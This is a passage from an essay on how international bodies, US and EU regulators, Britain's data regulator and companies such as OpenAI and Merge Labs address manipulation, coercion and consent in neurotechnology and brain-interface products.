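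The widest set of rules is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It isn't legally binding. Judging by Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it reflects two of the four conditions fairly well. To protect people's judgments, it recommends that states prohibit using neural data to manipulate people through recommender systems, and restrict using it to nudge them. To protect their freedom to leave, it recommends that people be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and that states ban direct or indirect pressure to adopt enhancements. If states took "indirect" seriously, the ban might cover pressure from colleagues who work twice as fast, though it's hard to see how anyone would enforce it.

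The recommendation also calls for stricter regulation of products that influence behaviour or foster addiction (Smedley, 2025). That comes closer to regulating goals, because a company would struggle to show that a product doesn't foster addiction without disclosing what the product is tuned to do.

On stimulation, UNESCO leaves the details to governments. It says they should prohibit enhancements that undermine dignity or identity and decide which others to allow. In a report dated August 2026, the UN Secretary-General recommended that states ban compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in their justice systems, including devices that alter brain activity, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). He also wants consent in those settings to be revocable. His recommendations don't bind governments either. Revocable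 consent helps people who want to stop using a device, but it wouldn't have helped the patients in Curtis's example, who needed theirs to keep working.

In the United States, the main barrier to stimulating healthy people's brains is probably medical regulation. Kenneth Shepard, who researches brain interfaces at Columbia University, said in 2019 that the Food and Drug Administration would approve an implant only if its benefits far outweighed its risks, and that surgery always carries a lot of risk (Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*). Methods that avoid surgery, such as Merge's ultrasound, might pass that test more easily. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices (Antonopoulos' *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*). The two agencies would therefore share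 responsibility for a device that reads the brain and connects to a chatbot.

European law restricts manipulation more directly. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems from manipulating people subliminally, but Colarocco points out in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that an infinite-scroll feed tuned by ordinary A/B tests, with no machine learning, would escape the ban. The Digital Services Act can still apply to a feed's design, as the Commission's case against TikTok shows. Britain has no special category for brain data. In 2026 its data regulator convened a jury of 20 members of the public, who were surprised to learn this. They wanted people to have to opt in, and doubted that standard terms and conditions could produce informed consent, according to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*.

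Companies have committed to less. When OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs in January 2026, it said Merge's mission was to maximize "human ability, agency, and experience". The announcement doesn't mention any limit on stimulating the brain, any promise not to tune the product for engagement, or what would happen to users if Merge closed. Merge is a young research company without a product, so it may be too early to expect these commitments. But "agency" in its mission could mean Maria's Sunday verdict or the number of things Tom does with his implant each day, and the second is much easier to measure.
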